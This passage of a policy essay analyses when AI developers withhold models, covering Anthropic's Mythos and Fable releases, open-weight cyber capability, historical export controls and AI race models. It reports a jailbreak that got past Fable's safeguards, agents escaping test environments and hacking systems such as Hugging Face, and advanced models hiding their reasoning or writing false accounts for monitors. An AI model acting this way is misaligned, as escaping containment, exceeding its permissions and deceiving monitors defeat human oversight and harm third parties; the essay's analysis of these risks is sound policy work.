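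Anthropic withheld only the model's release. Its staff had been using an early version since February 24, about six weeks before the decision became public. The computer scientist Bau (2026) nevertheless praised the company for pausing while its revenue from coding agents was growing fast and it faced fierce competition from OpenAI. He expected investors and the national security establishment to push it to end the pause quickly.

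Before Anthropic withheld Mythos, it had weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for developing dangerous models, earlier in the same year, according to a timeline in The Next Web. The policy had committed the company to hold back a model until the safeguards were adequate. The revised version made delay depend partly on Anthropic's position relative to its competitors. The Mythos decision shows that a developer may withhold a model without a strict commitment, but such a developer is also free to change its mind, so customers and rivals have less reason to count on its restraint.

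### The release and shutdown of Claude Fable

In June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class as Mythos, with strong safeguards. These included classifiers, separate programs that check for dangerous requests and block them, so Fable was closer to a weakened version of the withheld model. The Next Web's timeline, however, treats this as the release of the withheld model itself.

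Days after the release, the White House shut down Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by imposing export controls, according to Mowshowitz in *AI #173*. The administration had learned from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable would refuse a plain request to hack a server, but it would repair security flaws in code that a user supplied. The user could then work out from the repair how to attack unrepaired copies.

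Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak. Mowshowitz considers such a fix impossible, because a model can't write secure code without understanding what makes code insecure. Blocking every request to repair insecure code would make the model much less useful to programmers. Anthropic could instead offer these repairs only to customers it had checked, which would amount to a gated release of one skill.

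*Beware delaying public deployment* suggests that attackers probably have a greater advantage over defenders in biology than in computer security, but that a developer can refuse dangerous biology requests without hindering defenders much. Few people need help with a dangerous virus to do their jobs, while millions of programmers need help with insecure code. A weakened version is therefore more promising when the main fear is a biological weapon than when it is hacking.

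The government ordered the shutdown, so it doesn't count as withholding by Anthropic, but it did affect later choices. Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati report in *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model* that in the following weeks the administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 over security concerns. A company that has just seen a rival lose its main product overnight may agree to such a request whatever it thinks of the risk, so a slow release after the shutdown is weaker evidence of what the developer itself believed.

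### Accidents before release

During the summer, models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, got out of their test environments. Some hacked into real systems while pursuing the goals they had been given. In the best-known case, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

A release policy could not have prevented some of the worst of these accidents, including the Hugging Face hack, because the models involved had not been released. The companies had to restrict training and testing instead. OpenAI paused work in August after concluding that it could pose critical cybersecurity risks, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Spotted Unauthorized Actions By Agents* (2026). Anthropic paused some training and evaluations at the start of September after its agents took unauthorized actions.

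Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that each reassigned team had to meet security criteria before going back to its old work. Such criteria are more useful than a fixed date because each team returns when it has finished the security work, whether that is early or late. But Anthropic set the criteria itself and could relax them.

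Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which Claude had reached the open internet, as CBS News reported in *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says*. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer, and within hours it said it had paused training of its latest models. Slashdot's *After Dozens of Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, OpenAI Pauses Model Training* (2026) quotes the Associated Press on both announcements.

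Pausing training goes further than delaying a release because it can prevent a more dangerous model from being built. These pauses were only partial, though, and Axios pointed out in September that neither company was stopping. According to Fortune (2026), each was trying to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that it lost customers to a more capable rival.

Accidents of this kind can also lead to legal action even if the model is never released. Farrell (2026) reports in *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* that California sued OpenAI in November, calling it a "public nuisance". The suit followed the Hugging Face hack. If it succeeds, developers will have to account for damage done by models they never sell, which would make internal deployment a less attractive alternative to release.

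### Too dangerous to sell but not to use

By November, Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than the ones they were selling. Mills (2026) reported on November 24, in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that many of their employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

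The sources described models that were hard or impossible to contain in internal tests. Developers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch it breaking rules, but the most advanced models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a false account to satisfy the people monitoring them. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards success, adds to the difficulty because a capable model can learn to earn rewards by getting around a safeguard.

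The sources are anonymous, and "many" employees could mean a few dozen or several hundred. Worried employees are also more likely to talk to a reporter. But neither company disputed the main point in its reply. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The public had already seen some of the capabilities. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model had helped produce proofs for hundreds of other mathematical problems. Despite the pauses earlier in the autumn, the companies' internal models had evidently pulled ahead of their public ones.

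People inside the companies debated whether to stop releasing the most advanced models and use them only internally. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills. Withholding the models would be a strange response to the problems the sources described, because a model that deceives its monitors and breaks out of tests is also dangerous inside the company, where it may have access to source code, computing power and the training of its successor.

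Withholding a release can leave total risk unchanged if the internal model then advances faster. Suppose, with invented figures, that a released model carries 100 units of expected damage, 60 from misuse by customers and 40 from theft and unauthorized actions inside the company. Keeping the model internal removes the 60. But if the company uses the freed computing power to build a successor with two and a half times the internal risk, the remaining 40 units become 100. Customers are safer in this example, but the risk to others from a runaway or stolen model is greater.

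A wide gap between internal and public models can help defenders stay ahead of attackers. Developers can give trusted defenders their best models first, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, while attackers have only the public versions. *Beware delaying public deployment* says this may be the best strategy against catastrophic misuse, but that it is expensive and takes discipline. If a developer later gave in and released several generations of progress at once, attackers' capabilities would jump suddenly, and the earlier delays might have made things worse. The strategy also fails if a rival or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, closes the gap.

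### The delay announced on November 30

In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), arguing that capabilities were improving too fast for safety work to keep up. His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on November 30, described several steps that Anthropic was taking by itself.

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next generation of models by six weeks. It would start in January instead of November, as Constantin (2026) explains in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, mistakenly presents the six weeks as a delay in releasing a model, combined with limits on its use by employees. The next-generation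 model did not exist yet, so nobody could release it or use it internally. The limits on employees applied to another model, which Anthropic had already trained.

| Anthropic's step | What it holds back | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining by at least six weeks | The main training run of the next generation | Research, and the use and sale of current models |
| Pause general release until classifiers improve | Public access to new frontier models | Internal use |
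| Delay full internal deployment of one model | Wide use by staff | Limited use during further testing |
| Wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier | Use of that model in research to improve future models | Other uses |

Together these steps cover release, internal use and training, more than in any earlier case. The limits on internal use are the most unusual. They directly address the summer's accidents, and the developer loses some of the productivity that makes internal deployment attractive.

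It is less clear how much time the steps gain. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, used a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate that the pretraining delay would push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A six-week delay can set capabilities back by only a few days because research continues, and the training run that starts in January can include whatever Anthropic's staff discover in the meantime.

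The 14-day wait did better in the same forecasts because it repeats for every new model and so adds up, while the pretraining delay happens only once. If Anthropic applied the wait throughout the period when AI is taking over AI research, that research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. For the whole industry, Amodei proposes an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months. All these estimates have wide uncertainty ranges and depend on a model of progress that nobody can yet test.

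They also measure only part of what the delay was for. Anthropic wanted time to protect the next model's weights and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it acts as people intend. If six weeks of work made the weights much harder to steal, the delay would be worthwhile even if it postponed dangerous capabilities by only three days. Constantin reports that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that count is weak evidence of safety without some idea of how serious the issues were and how many remain.

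Reassigning staff may matter more than the date. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay and he would extend it if he was not satisfied by January.

### Safety or marketing

Sceptics think developers talk about danger because it sells. Calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises its power to customers and investors, and OpenAI faced this accusation over GPT-2. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department. Fudan University published an analysis that looks for commercial considerations behind the company's safety narrative. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) mentions a related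 suspicion, that Anthropic proposes strict rules to lock in its own lead.

The timing gives them some support. In September, *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was calling for a slower race while winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. The company went public on November 19 in an $81 billion offering, which *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) describes as the largest on record. Eleven days later it announced the delay, and its shares rose about 7 percent when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*).

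The rise in the share price is weak evidence that the delay was a marketing ploy. Current products stayed on sale, so the delay cost little revenue in the short run. Investors may have welcomed a lower risk of theft, lawsuits or another government shutdown, which would be commercial benefits of real safety work.

A model can be dangerous even if its developer exaggerates about it for commercial reasons. The Firefox result came from Anthropic's own tests, but dozens of organizations then had access to Mythos Preview, including competitors with no reason to overstate its abilities. The Hugging Face hack is even harder to explain as marketing, because it harmed another company and OpenAI is now defending a lawsuit.

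Other critics complain that Anthropic holds back too little. A coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared in November that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day the company went public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when doing so hurts the company and sometimes doesn't.

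Restraint is most convincing when it loses the developer money and outsiders can verify it. Pausing general release probably meets both conditions better than delaying pretraining, since a product that isn't on sale earns nothing and customers can see which models are available. The public has only Anthropic's word that the pretraining run would otherwise have started in November. The outside evaluators Anthropic now allows to work inside the company, including staff from the nonprofit METR, are better placed to check that claim.

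## When one supplier refuses and another supplies

A developer that holds back a model may protect few people if the customers it turns away can get something similar elsewhere. Whether they switch depends on how close the substitute is, how soon it goes on sale, and how badly they want it. An army at war will take a drone that often breaks down, while a company that was only curious about a chatbot may lose interest within a month.

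In the break-even rule, these conditions determine s, the share of withheld use that moves to a substitute. This share can exceed 1, because a cheaper product attracts buyers whom the first supplier would never have served. The substitute's relative risk, k, depends mostly on how much weaker the new supplier's controls are. However, only harm from the use that a refusal displaces is a result of the refusal. If the new supplier would have won the same customers anyway, the harm they do with its product should not be included.

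### Armed drones

The Missile Technology Control Regime is a voluntary 1987 agreement, now with 35 member states, to stop the spread of missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. It also covers large drones, those that can fly more than 300 kilometers with a payload of more than 500 kilograms, according to CNAS's *A new U.S. policy makes it (somewhat) easier to export drones* (2018). Members are supposed to apply a "strong presumption of denial" to exports of these drones, according to Ford's *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020).

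The United States turned down requests for armed drones from countries including Jordan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and all three bought them from China during the 2010s. China is not a member of the regime. It says the drones it exports fall just below the limits for the most restricted category, according to Al Majalla's *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global*. Few of China's drone customers are democracies.

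Horowitz (2017) counted about 17 countries with armed drones in June 2017, six or seven of which had acquired them in the previous two years. The United States had exported them to only one country. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute later counted 282 combat drones that China delivered to 17 countries in the decade to early 2023. It counted 12 from the United States, all delivered to France and Britain. The Congressional Research Service also lists Italy and Germany as recipients of large American drones, but that category includes unarmed ones.

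CNAS's *Proliferated Drones* concludes that the American limits did not significantly slow the spread of drones, because buyers could go to China or Israel. The Mitchell Institute (2021) goes further, arguing that American attempts to adjust the rules may have emboldened China to seek influence through drone sales. Both organizations wanted the United States to export more, and Horowitz helped write a CNAS report on the subject. But the order of events supports their arguments in the case of the Middle Eastern buyers.

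China would probably have sold armed drones even if the United States had sold them too, because Chinese drones were much cheaper and Washington would have refused some governments under any policy. But American refusals also gave China customers who could have afforded American drones. They helped create another supplier in Turkey, which developed its own armed drones after failing to get American ones and now exports them widely.

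A refused buyer may buy a substitute but rarely use it. In 2019 a US inspector general's report found that only one of Iraq's more than ten Chinese CH-4 drones was fully ready to fly. Jordan put its CH-4s up for sale that year. If a refused buyer's Chinese fleet flies a tenth as often as an American one would have, s is 0.1, and each flight would have to be more than ten times as dangerous for the refusal to increase risk.

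The Emirates had more success with Chinese drones. The BBC found evidence that one they operated killed 26 cadets in Tripoli in January 2020. For a buyer like this, s is close to 1, so refusing increases risk if the American drones would have come with stricter conditions on use. The American policy probably kept effective drones from some poorer air forces for several years but did little to restrain rich ones.

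The United States has since loosened its rules several times. In September 2025 it confirmed that it would review exports of long-range drones the same way it reviews exports of fighter aircraft, according to Army Recognition.

### Strong encryption

For much of the 1990s, American companies could generally export mass-market encryption software only if it used keys of 40 bits or fewer, because the government wanted to remain able to read foreign communications. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try, and 40 bits were too few to keep messages secure. In January 1997, a graduate student at Berkeley used about 250 computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

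Programmers abroad could write strong encryption themselves because researchers had published the methods. In 1995, two programmers in Australia released SSLeay, a free package for securing web connections. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, 149 more than a December 1997 count. At least 167 of the 805 used strong methods, such as Triple DES.

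These figures count products, not customers. The U.S. Department of Commerce argued that export controls could still be very effective because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's cryptography. The department administered the controls and so had a reason to defend them, but its argument had merit. Most people used a web browser from Netscape or Microsoft, and those outside North America usually got the weaker version, though few would have noticed the difference.

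For ordinary users, s was therefore probably low. It would have been much higher for foreign governments and careful criminals, who had the strongest reasons to look for something better. The United States most wanted to read these groups' messages, so the policy could have failed against its main targets even if s was low on average.

The United States dropped most of the limits in January 2000. *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016) later repeated the count and found at least 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States, according to Schneier on Security's *Worldwide Encryption Products Survey*. The two surveys used different methods, so the lower foreign figure doesn't show a decline. But a large foreign industry existed 16 years after most of the limits ended, which suggests many of the 805 products would have appeared even without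 the limits.

Unlike an armed drone, encryption mainly protects its user. Foreign customers who stayed with the 40-bit version were easier to spy on and rob, so going without the stronger version also carried a risk. The break-even rule leaves this out because it treats use that doesn't move to another supplier as having zero risk. The damage also outlasted the policy, because many websites continued to accept the weak export-grade methods. In March 2015, researchers showed that attackers could force secure connections to use them, and roughly a third of secure websites were vulnerable.

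### Face search

In 2011 Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, said the company had built face-recognition technology and decided not to release it because people could misuse it. Facebook later built an app that let employees identify colleagues and friends by pointing a phone at them, and ended the project without releasing the app. Neither company gave up face recognition altogether, and Facebook used it to suggest names for people in photographs until 2021.

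In January 2020 the New York Times revealed that Clearview AI, a small startup, had copied more than 3 billion photographs from Facebook and other websites. A customer could upload a picture of a stranger and get back matching photographs with links to their sources. Clearview said more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it in the past year. An earlier service, the Russian app FindFace, had opened in 2016, five years after Schmidt's remarks, and searched profile pictures on the social network VK.

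Clearview had far fewer resources than Google to protect its data, and it gave free trials to individual police officers, sometimes without their departments' knowledge. In February 2020 it told customers that an intruder had stolen its client list. These are signs that k was well above 1.

Even so, the restraint at Google and Facebook probably reduced total risk. Either company could have offered face search to hundreds of millions of people, including stalkers and abusive former partners. Clearview served mostly police, and a 2022 settlement barred it from selling its database to most private companies in the United States. If Clearview's use was 1 percent of what a public Google service would have attracted, each Clearview search would have to be almost 100 times as risky as a Google search for the refusal to do more harm than good. PimEyes, a face-search site open to the public, adds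 to that share, but it is far smaller than Google.

Clearview would probably have existed anyway. It relied on published research and public photographs, and by the late 2010s a small team could build a good face-matching system. Google had never offered the police such a product, so Clearview was not serving customers Google had refused. Facebook withheld its own search tool, but it could have done more by making it harder for others to copy its users' photographs and build one.

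### Google's chatbots before ChatGPT

Google described a chatbot called Meena in January 2020 but decided against a public demonstration, citing concerns about safety and bias. It announced a successor, LaMDA, in May 2021, and began letting a small number of people try a restricted version in August 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, almost three years after Google described Meena. ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in about two months. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023.

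Google's executives mainly worried that false or offensive answers from a chatbot would damage the company's reputation. A chatbot could also have cut into its search advertising. Breach risk was at most part of the reason Google held back, so the case is more useful for showing how demand shifts to another supplier than why organizations withhold AI.

No customers were waiting for LaMDA when Google withheld it, because few people knew they wanted such a product until they tried ChatGPT. A survey in 2021 would have found almost no demand that could move to another supplier. OpenAI would very likely have released ChatGPT whatever Google did, because it had been selling access to its language models since 2020 and needed the income. It had also trained ChatGPT to refuse many harmful requests, so ChatGPT was not obviously more dangerous per conversation than LaMDA would have been, and k was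 probably close to 1.

Under the rule, with k near 1, a delay reduces risk while it lasts. But no public program prepared schools, publishers or anyone else for chatbots during Google's delay, so the lower use in those months did little to reduce the risk afterward.

A company that withholds a model can't easily stop the people who built it from building another elsewhere. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, who had worked on Google's chatbots, quit in 2021 and founded Character.AI, which opened its own chatbots to the public in September 2022. Parents later sued both companies, alleging that Character.AI's chatbots had harmed their children.

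### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models are the most important substitutes for a restricted AI model, because no supplier can refuse a customer once the weights are online. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used results up to July 2026 to measure how far these models trail the frontier. AISI called two models similar if they solved about the same share of 70 short hacking tasks or got equally far through simulated attacks on whole networks. It treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer of those tests.

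Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses an index of hacking ability from the research group Epoch AI. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), examines whether GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, could build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview could.

| Source | Open-weight model | Closed models it resembled | Lag |
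|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, network attacks | GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry, combined index | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Best closed models of early 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Fasano and colleagues, complete exploits | GLM-5.3 (August 2026) | Claude Mythos Preview | Just under 5 months |

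The last two rows don't quite agree. A lag of six or seven months from August goes back to January or February, so on Barry's index GLM-5.3 had not yet caught up with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. Fasano and colleagues used a looser standard than an equal score, because they considered one ability that the two models share. The lag in their row also starts at the announcement, but it was about six months if counted from the first internal use of Mythos Preview in late February.

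Results also vary with the task. According to Z.ai's figures, reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent at finding known flaws, slightly ahead of Claude Mythos 5's 83.8 percent. On a test of building exploits for flaws, it scored 54.4 percent to Mythos 5's 78.0. On these figures, open-weight models have caught up sooner on the skill that defenders need most, since a company checking its own software mostly needs to find flaws, while an attacker also has to exploit them.

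The difference in exploitation can be large. In July, the UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) reports that in 41 tasks, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. The best closed models achieved it in 20 of them on average. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached step 28.5.

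An average can hide occasional successes. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, and an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. In October, the security company Irregular similarly found that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though the leading closed models still did better.

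The simulated networks were easier to attack than a well-run company's network, because nobody was defending them and setting off an alarm carried no penalty. This makes both kinds of model look more dangerous than they would be against a good defense. The lag is less affected, since every model had the same advantage.

The lag seems to be shrinking. AISI's internal tests had put it at 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. But both that range and the newer one are based on only a few models, and one strong release can change the figure by months. The published lags also leave out the more powerful models that Anthropic and OpenAI haven't released, so open-weight models are further behind the best existing models than the published figures indicate.

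Price may matter as much as ability. At advertised prices, AISI put the cost of a long simulated attack at about $85 with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. If two models are equally skilled, the cheaper one lets an attacker make more attempts for the same money, which is one way s can exceed 1.

### Z.ai's controls

Z.ai also held back, but only briefly. On August 14 it announced that it would delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, and that only selected security partners would have access in the meantime, Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai then published the weights under a license that lets anyone use and modify the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

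Two weeks is enough to test a model but not to repair much of the world's software. Z.ai had added filters for risky requests and trained GLM-5.3 to refuse malicious tasks. In simulated attacks, however, Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past these safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time. None of the techniques worked against the Claude models that had safeguards. The comparison comes from a competitor of Z.ai, but open-weight models have a structural weakness, because the developer can't ban users or stop them from removing the safeguards.

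Dividing those success rates would give an infinite k, because nothing got past Claude's safeguards in the tests. That can't be right as an estimate of risk, because the Fable 5 jailbreak showed that Claude's safeguards can fail too, and getting a model to help is only one step toward doing damage. The tests show that k is well above 1 when the choice is between a guarded model and GLM-5.3, but they don't show how far above.

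### Whether refused customers moved

A good substitute causes displacement only if people who couldn't get the restricted model use it instead. Z.ai openly tried to attract these users. Baptista and Chen report that it presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to Mythos's restricted access and argued that smaller security teams and open-source developers should also have advanced defensive tools. These statements show what Z.ai hoped to achieve, but they don't show how many of these people used GLM-5.3.

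Hugging Face, the AI platform that OpenAI's agents hacked, used GLM-5.2 for its own defense, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Defenders can run an open-weight model on their own computers, so they don't have to send details of unrepaired flaws to an outside company. For this kind of use, k may be below 1.

Nobody has published a count of organizations that wanted Mythos Preview, failed to get it and switched to an open-weight model. Download numbers wouldn't provide one, because they include students, researchers and companies that never wanted Mythos. Researchers could survey rejected applicants about what they used instead, but that would miss the many companies that never applied because they knew they had no chance.

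Attackers are even harder to count, and some may not have needed a new model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, describes tests by the security company AISLE in which freely available models detected several of the flaws Anthropic had publicized. But the researchers already knew where the flaws were and gave the models only the relevant code. Finding that code among millions of lines is most of the work. A skilled attacker could write a program that feeds code to a small model piece by piece, while a less skilled one would gain much more from Mythos.

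In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) used GLM-5.3 to test how dangerous an open release of Mythos would have been. In early October, more than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, he saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that releasing Mythos openly in April would have accelerated cyberattacks but not caused a disaster.

A wave of critical software flaws that people called "Black October" then came to light. At the end of the month, Lambert largely stood by his view but said he was nervous about it. More published flaws can mean that defenders are finding and fixing them, so the wave doesn't show that attackers had moved to GLM-5.3. The comparison with April is also imperfect because defenders had already had months with Mythos by the time GLM-5.3 appeared, which may be one reason GLM-5.3 did less damage.

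### What the delay bought

According to Fasano and colleagues, Project Glasswing's participants found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software while attackers had no comparable model. A security executive told Nolan that people at Anthropic had initially expected similar abilities to become widely available in 6 to 18 months. By Anthropic's account, it took less than six months, so even a repair plan based on the shortest estimate would have run late.

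Finding a flaw protects users only after someone repairs it and they install the repair. Until they install it, a published repair also shows attackers where the flaw is. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave GLM-5.3 some fixes that Mozilla had published for Firefox but not yet sent to users. With $1,000 worth of computing, the model built an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer as soon as a web page loaded. The attack worked against six recent Firefox releases.

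Software makers have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it, or attackers will exploit some of the flaws found during the delay. This is difficult for open-source projects because they develop their fixes in public.

The break-even rule can show how much the lag matters. Suppose an unrestricted release of Mythos Preview would have caused one unit of risk a month for a year. Anthropic withholds it, and after some months all the use it would have had moves to an open-weight model that is k times as risky. The table shows how large k can be before withholding increases the year's total risk, assuming defenses don't improve.

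| Months until the substitute arrives | Months of use after that | Highest k at which withholding breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 7 | 1.7 |
| 7 | 5 | 2.4 |

These limits are low, but k may not be much above 1 despite GLM-5.3's weak safeguards. The table compares GLM-5.3 with a Mythos Preview released without restrictions, which would also have helped attackers. If GLM-5.3 is worse at building exploits, k could be below 1.

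The table also assumes that attackers who had Mythos would have kept using it after GLM-5.3 came out. They might have switched anyway, because GLM-5.3 runs on their own computers, where no company can watch them. In that case, withholding Mythos lets Anthropic prevent the first months of misuse without increasing the later risk from GLM-5.3, however dangerous that model turns out to be. This is the main difference from the drone case, where the refused buyers would probably have bought from the United States.

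Withholding a model looks worse if the alternative was a well-guarded public release, which would have given most attackers little help and many defenders a lot. Anthropic moved in this direction when it released Fable 5 in June, but in *Who Pays?*, Surnow reports complaints from prominent security researchers that safeguards have made public models nearly useless for security work. Researchers who give up on the guarded models can turn to another supplier.

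### Small and foreign firms

Surnow, a research intern at the think tank CSIS, argues that gated release leaves small and foreign firms more exposed. Even after Anthropic expanded access to Mythos from about 50 organizations to about 200, most were still large multinationals. The White House also tried to bar foreign firms from using it. Criminals who find a large bank better protected may turn to a regional supplier.

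This is a reasonable prediction, but Surnow gives no figures comparing attacks on firms with and without access. Small firms had weaker security before Mythos, so a higher breach rate among them would not by itself show that the restriction caused it.

Excluded organizations also share in the benefits. A dentist's office that runs Windows and a standard web browser gains when Microsoft and Google use Mythos to fix them, provided it installs the updates. It probably has nobody who could have used the model directly. Exclusion most hurts firms that write their own software and have capable engineers but are left off the list because they are small or foreign. A medical-records company in Brazil, for instance, would have to wait for an open-weight model, which criminals would get on the same day.

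Nolan reports that some open-source developers want every defender to have such a model. Opening it to everyone would give attackers the same access, and approving more users would increase the chance of a leak. In the earlier example, where each organization had a 2 percent chance of letting an outsider in, expanding access from 50 organizations to 200 would raise the chance of at least one leak from 64 to 98 percent.

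To get around this, Surnow proposes that the AI company or a trusted third party scan a small firm's network with the restricted model and pass on the results, so the firm would never have access to the model. But whoever ran the scans would hold a list of unrepaired flaws at every customer, and a thief could use that list without Mythos.

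## Models of how rival developers respond to restraint

A developer that holds back may lose customers to its rivals, who may also change how fast they develop their own models. They could speed up to take the lead, carry on as before, or slow down because they feel less pressure. Developers have seldom held back for long enough to show which is most likely, so economists have studied the question with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

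Unilateral restraint means that one developer slows down or withholds its AI while its rivals remain free to continue. A common rule limits every competitor at once. If rivals ignore or exploit unilateral restraint, only a common rule will slow the industry much.

### The first model of an AI race

Much of this work builds on *Racing to the Precipice*, in which Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a level of precautions between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precautions wins. The chance that the winner's AI causes a disaster is 1 minus the winner's level of precautions, whatever levels the losers chose.

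If no team knows its own capability or any other team's, each chooses a precaution level of μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1, where n is the number of teams, μ is the highest capability a team could have, and e is enmity. Enmity is 0 if a team doesn't mind another team winning and 1 if it considers that as bad as a disaster. With μ at 1.5 and e at 1, three teams would each choose 0.5, for a 50 percent chance of disaster, and five would each choose 0.3, for a 70 percent chance.

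If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on its lead, Δ. It can take precautions of Δ/e before the second team finds it worthwhile to cut its own precautions and overtake. With e at 1, a lead of 0.6 leaves a 40 percent chance of disaster. If the leader had slowed down earlier and entered the race with half that lead, the chance would be 70 percent. If the second team had slowed down instead, the leader could have taken more precautions. Restraint by a leader can therefore increase the risk of disaster in this model, though the model leaves out anything useful the leader might do with the extra time.

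### A prize for one developer and a danger to all

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, presents a numerical model of a race among three developers. Each divides its computing power among research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. The race starts with a model that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed, with half of all computing power going to research, the race takes 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

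A catastrophe at any of the three developers wipes out what all of them have at stake. If there is no catastrophe, one developer wins a commercial prize, and arriving early improves its odds. A developer with a year's lead over two tied rivals would have a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three were tied.

Each month of delay gives safety research more time and so reduces the danger. Gan calculates how large that reduction must be before a developer will accept the delay. This hurdle is:

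Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Gan sets the number of developers, N, at 3 and their monthly discount rate, r, which measures impatience, at 0.25 percent. The parameter κ, which measures how strongly the odds of winning depend on arriving early, is 0.075. The prize's share of everything the developers have at stake, π, is one half.

With these values, a developer that arrives a month earlier gains 0.25 percent from getting its money sooner and 2.5 percent from better odds of winning the prize, or 2.75 percent. Its extra speed adds danger only through its own work, which is a third of the industry's. It therefore accepts a month's delay only if the same delay by all three developers would cut the danger by at least three times 2.75 percent, or about 8.3 percent. Of this, 0.25 points come from impatience, 0.50 from each developer controlling only a third of the danger, and 7.5 from competition for the prize.

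Under a common rule, the developers would finish at the same time, and one of them would win the prize however fast they went. Impatience would be their only reason not to delay, so the hurdle would fall to 0.25 percent. The developers would do best to cut research to 0.06 percent of their computing power. The race would then take 69 months, with a 6 percent chance of catastrophe.

### When one developer slows down

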